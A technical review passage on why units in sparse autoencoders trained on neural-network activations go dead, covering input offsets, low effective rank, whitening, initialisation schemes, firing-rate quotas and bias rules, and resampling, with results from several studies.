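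Anthropic described another approach in January 2025. It left c at zero and used a sample of the data to set each unit's bias so that the unit initially fired on a fraction 10,000/n of inputs, or 1% with a million units. A bias chosen this way has to cancel the unit's constant part, whatever its size, so it corrects for the offset one unit at a time. Anthropic considers this step important for avoiding dead units but did not report testing it in isolation.

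### Deaths in the first fifty steps

Simon and colleagues link the offset to units that are dead at initialisation, and treat separately the later deaths caused by strong penalties or high learning rates. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, found that a large offset is also associated with many deaths during training.

He trained autoencoders for 20,000 steps on activations from one layer of GPT-2, with 768 inputs and eight times as many units. The activations had an offset of 0.904. To change it, he moved them all along the direction of their mean, then kept their overall size the same. He counted a unit as dead if it was silent on 400,000 held-out tokens. These are the medians of five runs at a learning rate of 0.001:

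| Inputs | Offset γ | Dead after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean removed | 0 | 0% |
| Unaltered | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| Offset doubled | 1.8 | 22.8% |
| Offset × 4 | 3.6 | 83.7% |
| Offset × 8 | 7.2 | 99.1% |

The ReLU formula never exceeds 50%, so it cannot explain the last two rows. Norton checked directly and found that most units dead at the end had been alive at the start. At four and eight times the original offset, most of them were dead by step 50.

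The encoder's gradient suggests how this can happen so fast. It contains the factor x − c, which is nearly the same vector for every input when the offset is large. A step that lowers a unit's pre-activation on one input therefore lowers it on all inputs. With a small offset, the inputs point in different directions, so the same step would lower the pre-activation on some and raise it on others.

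Norton estimates that a single Adam step can move a unit's pre-activation by about the learning rate times the number of inputs. For 768 inputs of average size 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 0.77. Fifty steps in the same direction would move it by about 38.

If this estimate is right, the learning rate that kills half the units should halve when the number of inputs doubles, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Norton decided in advance to accept anything from 0.7 to 1.3, but he measured 0.670, so the test failed. He then noticed that he had made the smaller inputs by random projection but left the full-size ones in GPT-2's own coordinates, which matters because Adam adjusts each weight separately. When he randomly rotated the full-size inputs as well, the exponent was 0.971. He made this correction after seeing the first result, and he considers the evidence on step size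 weaker than the evidence on the offset.

The estimate gives the size of a step but not its direction. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov et al., 2026) gives a reason why early steps might tend to push units down. It proves that in an ordinary ReLU network with random weights, the expected gradient at the start of training lowers every positive pre-activation. Because the later layers are still random, a unit's output adds error on average, and shrinking the output reduces that error. When a layer's inputs also have a positive mean, its weights drift towards negative values, and they drift faster at higher learning rates. But the proof assumes that the later weights are independent of the pre-activations. This is not true of an autoencoder whose encoder starts as a copy of its decoder, so the result may not apply there.

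Norton's clearest evidence for centring comes from a higher learning rate, 0.003. At that rate, subtracting the mean from GPT-2 activations reduced the share of dead units from 40.7% to 0.5%. Even an offset below 1, which is harmless according to the ReLU formula, can therefore kill units when the learning rate is high.

The sparsity penalty complicates these results. Norton held the overall size of the inputs fixed, so a larger mean made the varying part smaller. If size means root-mean-square length, raising the offset to eight times its original value shrinks the varying part by a factor of about 5.4. For reconstructing that part, this is like multiplying the L1 coefficient by 5.4, which could kill many units by itself. Removing the mean from unaltered activations has a much smaller, opposite effect, like dividing the coefficient by about 1.35.

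Norton repeated the experiment with a penalty matched to the varying part, and again with no penalty. In both cases, the share of dead units was higher at eight times the original offset than at the original, so the penalty is not the whole explanation. But the share fell slightly at some steps, which broke the rule he had set in advance that it must never fall. Without a penalty, many units also died at the original offset, and he could not explain why.

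He tested only one layer of one language model, in short runs without any method for reviving dead units, and he chose the later experiments after seeing the earlier results.

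## Too few directions in the data and too few places in the code

Centring removes the constant part of the input, but some units can still go unused. If the data vary along only a few directions, most randomly initialised units respond to the same few signals, and those that respond weakly are never selected for the code. Units are more likely to be left out when the code has few places per input.

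### Inputs on a line

Suppose all the centred inputs lie on one line, so that each input is a number s times a fixed vector e. Unit i then has the pre-activation s(wᵢ · e), so the order of the pre-activations depends only on the sign of s. A TopK autoencoder with k = 64 selects the 64 units with the largest wᵢ · e when s is positive, and the 64 with the most negative wᵢ · e when s is negative. Only 128 units can fire, so if the autoencoder has 8,192 units, 98.4% are dead, although about half of the dead units have a positive pre-activation on any given input.

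The calculation extends to inputs that vary equally in d directions and not at all in the rest. What matters is how much of a unit's weight vector lies within those d directions. If that part is long enough, some input will point the same way and lift the unit into the top k. For random unit-length weights and m input dimensions, m times the squared length of that part approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The cutoff is the t_k of the offset formulas, so

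share dead ≈ P(χ²_d < t_k²)

These are the results for 8,192 units, assuming enough inputs to cover the d directions:

| Equally strong directions | Dead at initialisation, k = 64 | Dead at initialisation, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | 95% | 82% |
| 4 | 79% | 52% |
| 10 | 17% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

By this estimate, twenty equally strong directions are enough to give nearly every unit a chance, even if the input has thousands of dimensions.

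### Evo1 and whitening

The genomic model Evo1 is close to the top of that table. Simon and colleagues found that 4 of its 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Without centring, 96% of the units were dead at initialisation: 17% never had a positive pre-activation, and 79% had one but never reached the top 64. With centring, every unit had a positive pre-activation at least once, but 73% still never reached the top 64. The formula gives 79% for four equal directions, which is close for such a crude model. After training, about 58% were still dead.

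The variance of a unit's pre-activation is wᵢᵀΣwᵢ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In Evo1, this variance depends almost entirely on how closely the unit aligns with the top few principal components. The median variance of live units was 2.9 times that of dead units. Variance did not separate the two groups completely because, as in the one-line example, a unit that responds to the same signal as a stronger unit peaks on the same inputs and never exceeds it.

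Centring cannot fix this, because subtracting one vector from every input leaves Σ unchanged. Whitening rotates the inputs onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. Σ then becomes the identity matrix, so every unit-length weight vector has a pre-activation variance of 1. The same few components also no longer dominate the pre-activations, because all 4,096 contribute equally. With whitening, no unit was dead at initialisation.

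Simon and colleagues also whitened the data to varying degrees, replacing each component's variance λ with λ^(1−α). The share of dead units fell steadily as α rose and reached zero at about α = 0.6. At that setting, a component that started with 10,000 times another's variance still has about 40 times as much, so eliminating dead units does not require equal variances. Rescaling the original input entries to equal variance, without the rotation, only lowered the share from 73% to 49%, because the entries were still correlated with one another.

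The drawback of whitening is that it changes the training objective, because squared error on whitened inputs counts all components equally. In Evo1, the 4,092 components that held 1% of the variance would make up 99.9% of what the autoencoder has to reconstruct. Some of that may be useful structure and some may be noise.

Few models need whitening. Apart from Evo1, only early layers of four models (DINOv3-7B, ESM2-3B, ESM3 and ProGen2-base) still had more than 20% of units dead at initialisation after centring, and the highest figure was 26%. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the variance is spread over, is below about 2% of the input dimensions. Three other layers below that threshold had at most 2.3% of units dead after centring, so a low effective rank indicates a risk of dead units but doesn't reliably predict them.

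### Attention outputs

Language models have a milder version of the problem in one particular place. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, compared the three sites by effective rank. For each site they collected 10 million vectors, subtracted the mean and computed the singular values s₁, s₂, … of the resulting matrix, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components. Then

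pⱼ = sⱼ / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Effective rank is the exponential of an entropy, like the effective number of units, but computed over directions. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for residual streams and MLP outputs. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was 2,506 for the attention output and 3,611 for the residual stream.

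In a second test, Wang and colleagues set the activations at one site to zero, then restored them one principal direction at a time and measured how much of the language model's performance returned. Recovering 99% of the lost performance took 39% of the directions for the attention output and 97% for the residual stream.

In its last step, the attention block uses a matrix to combine the outputs of its heads. Wang and colleagues traced much of the compression to this matrix, which shrinks some directions far more than others. They also suggest that the heads write into overlapping sets of directions.

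The contrast between the sites has exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output (990 against 1,122), and the same was true of Qwen3-8B on computer code.

The 60% here and the 2% threshold for whitening are on different scales, because Simon and colleagues compute effective rank from variances instead of standard deviations. If one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and nine others have 1, the effective rank is 5.7 from standard deviations and 1.6 from variances.

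### Does low rank kill units?

Llama Scope is a public collection of autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Among those with 32,768 units and an L0 of 50, Wang and colleagues found that the number of dead units was closely related to the effective rank of the inputs. The autoencoders with many dead units were those for the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two layers. These outputs also had the lowest effective ranks.

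They then trained their own autoencoders on three layers, with the same settings for both sites. With 32,768 units and an L0 of 64, the dead shares were:

| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Attention output: dead | Residual stream: effective rank | Residual stream: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 76% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 55% | 3,611 | 8% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 57% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

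Effective rank separates the two sites well but does not explain the differences between layers. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, but 46% of the units were dead on layer 15 and 0.3% on layer 23 at an L0 of 32.

The mechanism that kills units in Evo1 cannot be the cause here. The effective rank is above 2,000, and about twenty directions are enough to give nearly every unit a chance of firing at initialisation, so low dimension alone should leave hardly any unit dead at that point. If low dimension matters, it must act during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that optimisation dynamics or competition between units may explain the dead units, but they leave the cause open. An offset could also contribute, since they started all the biases at zero and did not subtract the mean before encoding.

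### Active Subspace Initialization

Whatever the mechanism, Wang and colleagues reasoned that random weights are a poor match for data that mostly vary in some directions. Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes the starting weights and leaves the data alone:

1. Take a batch of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Compute the principal directions and keep the strongest ones. They kept 768 of 4,096.
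3. Give each unit a random decoder vector, then project it onto the space that those 768 directions span.
4. Copy the decoder vectors into the encoder, and train as usual.

The weights can leave that space once training begins. On the attention output of layer 15, with 32,768 units and k = 50, starting them there reduced the average number of dead units from 16,144 to 4 and the normalised reconstruction error from 0.334 to 0.317. Keeping anywhere from 256 to 2,048 directions worked well. Projecting onto the same number of random directions made the results worse on every measure, so the choice of directions matters.

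The gains were smaller elsewhere. On layer 7, the number of dead units fell from 25,836 to 5,308, perhaps because 768 directions were too many for a layer with a lower effective rank. On layer 15's residual stream, the method made little difference.

This kind of autoencoder reconstructed the weaker directions about as well as an ordinary one did (a mean squared error of 0.00334 against 0.00350), and neither had any units that pointed mainly along those directions.

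The projection could also work partly by reducing the offset. If the mean vector has no special relation to the 768 directions, projecting onto them keeps only about 43% of its length but most of the variation. A random projection would shrink the mean and the variation by the same factor, so the comparison with random directions cannot rule this out. Comparing the two initialisations on centred inputs would test this explanation.

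The method also depends on starting with a sparse code. It barely helped JumpReLU autoencoders whose L0 began high and fell gradually, and it failed when k followed a similar schedule. Wang and colleagues observed that while many units are active at once, units drift out of the chosen directions. For such schedules they recommend training on the reduced data until L0 reaches its target, then returning to the full space.

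The headline result combines Active Subspace Initialization with SparseAdam, which together cut the dead share from 87% to under 1% in an autoencoder with one million units on the attention output of layer 15. At that width, the initialization alone still left many units dead, more than AuxK did. SparseAdam replaces Adam and avoids the oversized steps that Adam takes after a unit has been inactive for a long time.

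The method is a poor substitute for whitening on Evo1. One or two components dominate any set of 768, so the same few units still have the highest activations. Simon and colleagues found a low share of dead units only when they used 1 or 2 directions, which means all 8,192 units start on a single line or plane.

### How many places, how many units

The average firing rate is L0/n, so it halves when the number of places halves or the number of units doubles. The autoencoders that Wang and colleagues trained on the attention output of layer 15 show both effects. The number of live units is in brackets.

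| L0 | 16,384 units | 32,768 units | 65,536 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 69% dead (5,100) | 80% dead (6,600) | 87% dead (8,400) |
| 64 | 42% dead (9,600) | 55% dead (14,900) | 67% dead (21,300) |
| 128 | 15% dead (13,900) | 26% dead (24,400) | 37% dead (41,200) |

Adding units always raised the share of dead units here, but it also raised the number of live ones. Quadrupling the number of units multiplied the number of live units by 1.6 at an L0 of 32 and by 3 at an L0 of 128.

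When the numbers of places and units were doubled together, the dead share fell from 69% to 55% and then 37%. It also fell in all five other sets of autoencoders, so the ratio of places to units is not all that matters. The formulas for deaths at initialisation depend on k and n only through k/n, so the extra effect of L0 probably comes from training. A likely reason is that the number of concepts in an input doesn't depend on how many units the autoencoder has. If there are fewer places than concepts, the weaker concepts never get a place, and a unit that could represent one has no use.

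Adding units does not always increase the share that are dead. On the residual stream of layer 23, with an L0 of 64 or 128, between 0.07% and 0.15% of units were dead at every width. Having too few places in the code seems to do the most harm when something else already puts units at a disadvantage.

*Explanations that Transfer* gives a similar comparison for autoencoders that rewrite whole medical texts and queries. The inputs came from two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. These are the results without an auxiliary loss for dead units:

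| k | Gemini embeddings, 9,216 units | BGE embeddings, 3,072 units |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29% dead | 5.4% dead |
| 128 | 14% dead | 1.2% dead |
| 256 | 4% dead | 1.0% dead |

The Gemini autoencoder has three times as many units for the same number of places, which is consistent with its higher shares of dead units, but the embeddings also differ. The settings for each k were chosen by retrieval performance, so settings other than k may also differ between rows.

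Raising k reduces the number of dead units but also makes the code less sparse, to a degree that varies. On the Gemini embeddings, going from 64 to 256 places increased the number of live units from about 6,500 to 8,800. Most of the new places went to units that were already live, and the average firing rate of live units rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. On the attention output of layer 15, with 65,536 units, going from 32 to 128 places increased the number of live units almost fivefold, and their average firing rate fell slightly, from 0.38% to 0.31%. In that case, the additional places spread the code across more units without making individual units less selective.

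### Deaths when there is plenty to learn

Data whose true features are known can show whether dead units are surplus. The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present in each input. Their autoencoders had 4,096 units, so features always outnumbered units.

Even so, units died when places were scarce. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45, with five runs at each setting, and counted dead units over a million samples. At an L0 of 15, less than half the number of features in a typical input, the count rose for BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, and the Matryoshka design lost the most units. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some inputs get more places than others. The Matryoshka design does the same, but also requires the first 128 units to reconstruct the input by themselves, as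 well as the first 512 and the first 2,048.

L1 autoencoders had no problem with dead units as long as the penalty rose gradually from zero, here over the first third of training. Matching pursuit had no dead units at any setting. It chooses units one at a time, subtracting what each one explains before choosing the next. The overlap therefore no longer counts toward a unit that repeats a stronger one, and a unit that explains something else can be chosen next. An ordinary TopK encoder doesn't do this subtraction, so it can choose several similar units for the same input.

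### Very wide autoencoders

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, of which about 2%, 35% and 65% were dead. The number of live units still grew, from about 1 million to 2.7 million and then 12 million. The same year, Gao and colleagues reported that only 7% of the 16 million units in their GPT-4 autoencoder were dead. They trained it with AuxK and started the encoder as a copy of the decoder. Without such measures, up to 90% of units died in their experiments.

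In 2026, Wang and colleagues trained million-unit autoencoders. With standard TopK training, 87% of the units died, compared with 2% in Templeton and colleagues' autoencoder of about the same width. The two runs differ in the language model, the site, the sparsity method and the amount of training data. Wang and colleagues also allowed only 50 active units per token, at a site where units die easily even when an autoencoder has just 16,384.

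## Training rules that make every unit take part

TopK selection and the L1 penalty act on one input at a time, so neither accounts for how often a unit fires across the data. Other training rules set a requirement for each unit, such as a target for its mean activation or a quota of inputs on which it must fire. Researchers developed several of these rules between 2011 and 2014 for hidden layers of a few thousand units at most. They have since returned to versions of the same idea for autoencoders trained on language models.

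### A target for mean activation

Ng, in *Sparse autoencoder*, his lecture notes from 2011, adds a penalty that keeps every unit's mean activation near a target ρ, such as 0.05. Write ρ̂ᵢ for the mean activation of unit i over the training set. Each unit then adds the following to the loss, multiplied by a weight:

KL(ρ‖ρ̂ᵢ) = ρ ln(ρ/ρ̂ᵢ) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ᵢ))

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here the two distributions are coins that land heads with probabilities ρ and ρ̂ᵢ. The penalty is zero when ρ̂ᵢ equals ρ and rises on either side. Its slope is

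−ρ/ρ̂ᵢ + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ᵢ)

A negative slope means that the penalty falls if the unit becomes more active.

| Mean activation of the unit | Slope with ρ = 0.05 | Slope with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −49 | 1.001 |
| 0.005 | −9 | 1.005 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

With a target of 0.05, the penalty acts much more strongly on a unit that is ten times too quiet than on one that is ten times too active. The last column shows the effect of setting the target ρ to zero, as Arpit and colleagues did in their experiments, which left the weight λ as the only setting to tune. The penalty for each unit then becomes −λ ln(1 − ρ̂ᵢ), which for small ρ̂ᵢ is almost exactly the L1 penalty λρ̂ᵢ. It lowers the activation of every unit, including the quietest, and is smallest when all units are dead.

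Even with a positive target, the penalty's effect depends on the activation function, because the chain rule multiplies the penalty's slope by the function's slope. Ng used the sigmoid, which turns any pre-activation into a number between 0 and 1 and has slope z(1 − z) at output z. If a unit gives the same output on every input, the product of the two slopes is exactly ρ̂ᵢ − ρ. A unit stuck at 0.001 therefore has a gradient of −0.049 on its pre-activation, and a unit stuck at one in a billion has a gradient of −0.05. The sigmoid is almost flat at such low outputs, but the penalty is steep enough to compensate, so it still pushes a unit's output up however low that output is.

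The penalty can prevent a ReLU unit from dying but can't revive a dead one. A dead ReLU unit has an activation and slope of exactly zero on every input, so the term ρ/ρ̂ᵢ divides by zero. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator gives a huge number instead, but the chain rule multiplies it by zero. The penalty can still help a unit that fires occasionally. If a unit has an activation of 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest, it gets the full −49 on that one input.

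Makhzani and Frey also point out that the mean activation of a ReLU unit can exceed 1, which makes the logarithm of 1 − ρ̂ᵢ undefined. They found that the penalty worked only for certain targets and that its weight was hard to choose. The target also applies to the mean activation and not to the firing rate, so a unit that outputs 0.05 on every input has a penalty of zero, although its output conveys nothing about the input.

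### Quotas of inputs

Winner-take-all autoencoders, which Makhzani and Frey proposed as an alternative, replace the penalty with a fixed quota:

1. Compute the ReLU activations of all the units on a batch of inputs.
2. For each unit, keep the largest k percent of its activations in the batch and set the others to zero.
3. Reconstruct the inputs from the activations that remain, and pass gradients only through those.

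With a batch of 100 and a quota of 5%, each unit keeps five activations. This method ranks the inputs for each unit, rather than the units on each input as TopK does, so a unit's weak activations don't have to exceed those of stronger units. According to Makhzani and Frey, every unit therefore receives an update on every batch, however small the quota. Their earlier TopK autoencoder needed a gradual schedule to avoid dead units at low sparsity levels.

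The quota does not guarantee every unit a gradient, because the ReLU is applied before the selection. If a unit's pre-activation is negative for every example in the batch, its five largest activations are all zero and it gets no gradient. Makhzani and Frey also removed the quota after training and used the plain ReLU activations, so a unit's final firing rate can differ from 5%.

A linear classifier trained on the codes to recognise MNIST digits had an error rate of 1.20% with 2,000 units and a quota of 5%, against 1.35% for the TopK autoencoder. The difference is 15 images in a test set of 10,000.

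Romero and colleagues tried to make the network use every unit exactly equally often. Their method builds a target table in which each input activates one unit and each of n units is active on N/n of the N inputs. Every unit has a counter, and all the counters start at the same value. For each input in turn, the algorithm selects the unit whose output minus its counter is highest, writes a 1 for that unit in the table, and adds n/N to its counter. Training then reduces the squared difference between the network's outputs and the table, without reconstructing the inputs.

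The outputs are sigmoid values between 0 and 1, and a unit that has filled its quota has a counter of about 1, which Romero and colleagues say prevents its selection. However, the printed rule can still select such a unit. Suppose there are two units and four inputs, unit 1 always outputs 0.9, and unit 2 always outputs 0.1. Each selection adds 0.5 to the selected unit's counter. The algorithm gives the first two inputs to unit 1 and the third to unit 2. On the fourth input the scores are −0.1 and −0.4, so the algorithm selects unit 1 again, giving it three inputs and unit 2 only one.

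The rule still prevents unused units. A unit that has never been selected has a positive score and a unit with a full quota has a negative one, so no unit can exceed its quota while another is unused. The other units' combined quotas are too small to cover all the inputs.

On STL-10, a set of colour photographs with few labels, a classifier using 1,600 of these units was 56.6% accurate. The closest comparison is OMP-1, which also assigns one unit to each input but doesn't equalise how often the units are used. With OMP-1, accuracy was 51.8%, or 53.1% with whitened inputs. The two methods also use different activation functions, so equal use may not account for the whole gain.

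Sparse filtering, the method of Ngiam and colleagues, enforces high dispersal instead of equal firing rates. With inputs as rows and units as columns, it works as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of each unit's weighted input, very slightly smoothed.
2. Divide each column by its length (the square root of its summed squares), so that every unit has the same mean squared activation.
3. Divide each row by its length.
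4. Adjust the weights to make the sum of all the entries as small as possible.

After step 3, a row sums to 1 if only one unit is active and to √n if all n units are equally active, so a low total means the rows are sparse. The absolute value has a slope close to 1 or −1 almost everywhere, so units cannot die as they do with ReLU.

Sparse filtering was 53.5% accurate on STL-10, but the same network with random weights reached 50.2%, so learning added only about three points. In a test of speech sound recognition, sparse filtering scored 75.7%, slightly below sparse coding at 76.8%.

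### Setting the bias by firing rate

More recent methods control the firing rate through each unit's bias. Anthropic's starting biases, described earlier as a remedy for the offset, make each of n units fire on a fraction 10,000/n of inputs. The method finds the value that a unit's pre-activations exceed on that fraction of a data sample, then shifts the bias so that this value falls on the unit's threshold.

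About 10,000 units are then active on each input at the start, whatever the width of the autoencoder. With 34 million units, each fires on about 0.03% of inputs. The rule makes less sense for narrow autoencoders. With 16,384 units, each would fire on 61% of inputs, and with fewer than 10,000 units, the fraction would exceed 1.

Units are used equally here only at the start of training. The sparsity penalty rises from zero throughout training, and the starting biases don't keep a unit at its initial activation rate. A unit can therefore move to whatever rate suits the concept it learns, but it can also die. Anthropic separately applies a small penalty to inactive units.

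Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control the rate throughout training. Gradient descent adjusts the weights but not the units' biases. Every 50 steps, a separate rule measures each unit's firing rate on recent inputs and changes its bias:

- If the rate is above a target p, the rule lowers the bias by a small fraction of the unit's highest recent pre-activation. Subtracting the full amount would silence the unit on all those inputs.
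- If the rate is below one in a million, the rule raises the bias by a small fraction of the average highest pre-activation among live units.
- If the rate is anywhere between these limits, the bias stays the same.

So p is an upper limit, and the lower limit is far below it. The rule can also revive a dead ReLU unit, because it changes the bias without a gradient. But it never raises a bias above zero. If a unit's weights alone keep it below zero on every input, as happens when the data have a large offset, the unit stays dead until the weights or the shared bias c change. Anthropic's starting biases are not capped at zero.

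The floor may also affect units that activate rarely but are not dead. If the rule examines fewer than a million inputs at a time, a unit's measured rate is below one in a million only when the unit never activates in the sample. The rule would then raise the bias of a rare unit that didn't activate in the sample, as well as that of a dead one.

Chen and colleagues prove that a version with a single target recovers every true concept when the data fit their statistical model, in which each input is a sparse sum of concepts. The proof also requires other conditions, which real activations may not meet.

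### Common and rare concepts

One argument for equal use is that equal firing rates would make the code carry the most information if all units were equally informative when active. But concepts in real data are not equally common. For illustration, the true features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark have base probabilities ranging from 0.05% to 40%.

Suppose an autoencoder with 4,096 units and an L0 of 34 had to use all its units equally on such data. Each unit would fire on 0.83% of inputs. The most common feature would need at least 48 units to cover all its occurrences. A unit for the rarest feature would have to fire about 17 times as often as the feature occurs, so 94% of the unit's activations would be on inputs without that feature.

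When Makhzani and Frey used a large quota, their units learned small, local pieces of MNIST digits that were too primitive to help with classification. A smaller quota produced longer pen strokes and better results. When they made the quota too small, the units became "too global" and no longer divided the digits into parts.

A convolutional version, which slides 64 filters across the picture and keeps only each filter's strongest response, behaved similarly. Without a quota, every filter contributed to every picture. A quota of 20% gave rarer and more useful features, but at 5% the features were "too diverse and rare" to separate the digits into parts.

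One explanation is that a single unit cannot represent a stroke found in a fifth of all digits if each unit may fire on only 5% of them. Several units must then share the stroke, each firing on digits that are also similar in other ways, which makes the units look more like whole digits. But the stricter quota also reduced the average number of active units per picture from about 13 to 3, so each one had to reconstruct more of the digit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from equal use and how much from having too few active units.

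*The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) gives clearer evidence from a neighbouring field. It shows that several popular methods for training image networks without labels favour features that divide the images into groups of equal size.

In one experiment, researchers pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph and made some digits more common than others. The most common digit appeared only about three times as often as the rarest. A network trained to form groups of equal size discarded the digit, so the images it treated as most similar had different digits. When the target group sizes followed the digits' actual frequencies, the network represented the digit.

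They then trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which some species are much more common than others. Replacing equal targets with the true species frequencies raised accuracy at identifying species from 29.1% to 32.1%. A rough power law, in which sizes fall steadily with rank, gave 30.1%. When they trained on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal in size, the power law lowered accuracy on the same species test from 41.9% to 22.0%. The best target therefore depends on the data.

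The make-up of each batch mattered too. Assran and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet batches that contained only two or eight of the 1,000 classes, although each image was as likely to appear as before. Three methods that favour groups of equal size lost between 11 and 18 points of accuracy, while two methods that do not lost less than one point. Winner-take-all quotas could have the same weakness, because each unit must fill its quota from whatever the batch contains. Shuffling the data thoroughly would reduce the risk.

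### Looser targets

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) provides the most direct test of such a rule in sparse autoencoders. Feature Choice is a modern form of the winner-take-all rule, in which each unit keeps its largest pre-activations in a batch of tokens. Its formula has no ReLU before the selection, so even a unit with only negative pre-activations gets a gradient.

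Ayonrinde compared equal quotas with quotas that follow Zipf's law, which approximately describes word frequencies in English. The unit of rank i gets a quota proportional to 1/(i + β), with β about 6.8 for GPT-2. Zipf quotas preserved over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas did when the reconstructions replaced its activations.

The comparison may also favour Zipf quotas because Ayonrinde's procedure first trains the autoencoder without quotas and adds them only in a final stage. If the version with equal quotas started the same way, its units already had unequal firing rates, and equal quotas would have disrupted them more than Zipf quotas did. The Zipf curve came from the firing rates of units in trained autoencoders, which may not match the frequencies of concepts. Ayonrinde suggests that units that are very active early in training get more gradient and so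 become more widely useful, which would by itself produce unequal rates.

Zipf quotas also only partly solve the problem of rare concepts. The widest of the main experiments had about 24,600 units, with 0.8% of them active, and batches of 1,536 tokens. Equal quotas would give each unit about 12 tokens per batch, while the Zipf formula gives the rarest unit about 1.5, or one token in 1,000. If that unit's concept occurs once in a million tokens, 99.9% of the unit's activations must be on unrelated text.

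Ayonrinde reports no dead units with Feature Choice, even at 16 million and 34 million units. This is weak evidence that the units represent anything useful, because a quota requires each unit to fire even if it is not useful. If 0.8% of 34 million units were active, the code would also be far less sparse than that of Templeton and colleagues' autoencoder of the same size, with an L0 of about 270,000 rather than under 300.

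Ayonrinde also describes a milder measure, an extra loss for units that are "dying" but not yet dead. It applies only to units that are in the least active quarter and fire at less than 60% of the rate the Zipf curve predicts for their rank.

Chen and colleagues instead divide the units into ten equal groups, with ceilings that fall by a constant ratio from 10% to 0.1% of inputs. This is meant to let a common concept such as "cat" use a unit with a high ceiling and a rare one such as "marmoset" use a unit with a low one. They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with 66,000 units. At equal sparsity, the grouped version reconstructed activations better than the single-target version in every experiment. It also did better than an L1 penalty and about as well as TopK.

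The ceilings were loose overall. On one layer, the grouped autoencoder had about the same reconstruction loss as a TopK autoencoder with 300 active units. The two methods performed similarly at equal sparsity, so the grouped autoencoder's L0 was probably near 300, or 0.45% of the units. The ceilings average 2.5%, so the units fired at about a fifth of the permitted rate overall.

A few units also exceeded the highest ceiling. The rule would normally keep lowering the bias of a unit whose concept occurs on more than 10% of inputs, possibly until the unit stopped firing. Chen and colleagues prevent this by never lowering a bias below −1. Even with this limit, reducing the highest ceiling to 5% made reconstruction worse. When the highest ceiling was 50%, the choice of the lowest ceiling made little difference.

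These comparisons measured reconstruction loss and the average activation fraction, which cannot show how many units were dead. The results favor varied ceilings over a single one but do not establish how much of the gain came from keeping more units alive.

The density penalty in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* sets no target firing rate, so common and rare concepts can fire at different rates. The penalty is calculated for each unit over a whole batch, and is about 0.8 for activations that follow a bell curve and much lower for a unit that fires on a few inputs. It therefore still favours units that fire on very few inputs, and it does nothing to stop a unit from firing too rarely to learn.

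## Bringing dead units back during training

Quotas and targets are used to keep units from dying. Many large autoencoders are instead trained with methods meant to revive units after they die. The ordinary loss gives a dead unit no gradient, so these methods have to replace the unit's weights or add a new source of gradient.

### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues replaced the weights of dead units with copies of inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They trained for a million steps of 8,192 inputs each and resampled four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. Each round went as follows:

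1. Find the units that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. For each dead unit, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn.
4. Rescale that input to length 1 and use it as the unit's decoder vector.
5. Rescale the same input to a fifth of the average length of the live units' encoder weights, use it as the unit's encoder weights, and set the unit's bias to zero.
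6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that changed.

Step 5 makes the new unit fire weakly so that it disturbs the rest of the network as little as possible. Suppose the live encoder vectors have an average length of 1 and c is zero. A unit resampled on the toy input (3, 4) gets the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder weights (0.12, 0.16). Its activation on that input is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but it would need an activation of 5 to reconstruct the input by itself. Training can then strengthen the unit if it is useful.

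Resampling dead units gave better results than leaving them alone or giving them fresh random weights. But each round of resampling caused a sudden jump in the loss, and training diverged if the rounds came too often. Tang and colleagues used a similar method on Llama.

Under this schedule, a unit that stopped firing after step 87,500 would not qualify to be brought back at step 100,000. There was no later round, so it could stay dead for the remaining 900,000 steps.

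The 12,500-step window covers about 102 million inputs. A long window is sensible because resampling erases a unit's weights, and a shorter window would destroy more units that work but rarely fire. But the long window also keeps failing units in the ultralow density cluster from being resampled. A unit that fires once in 10 million inputs would fire about ten times in the window, so it would almost never count as dead.

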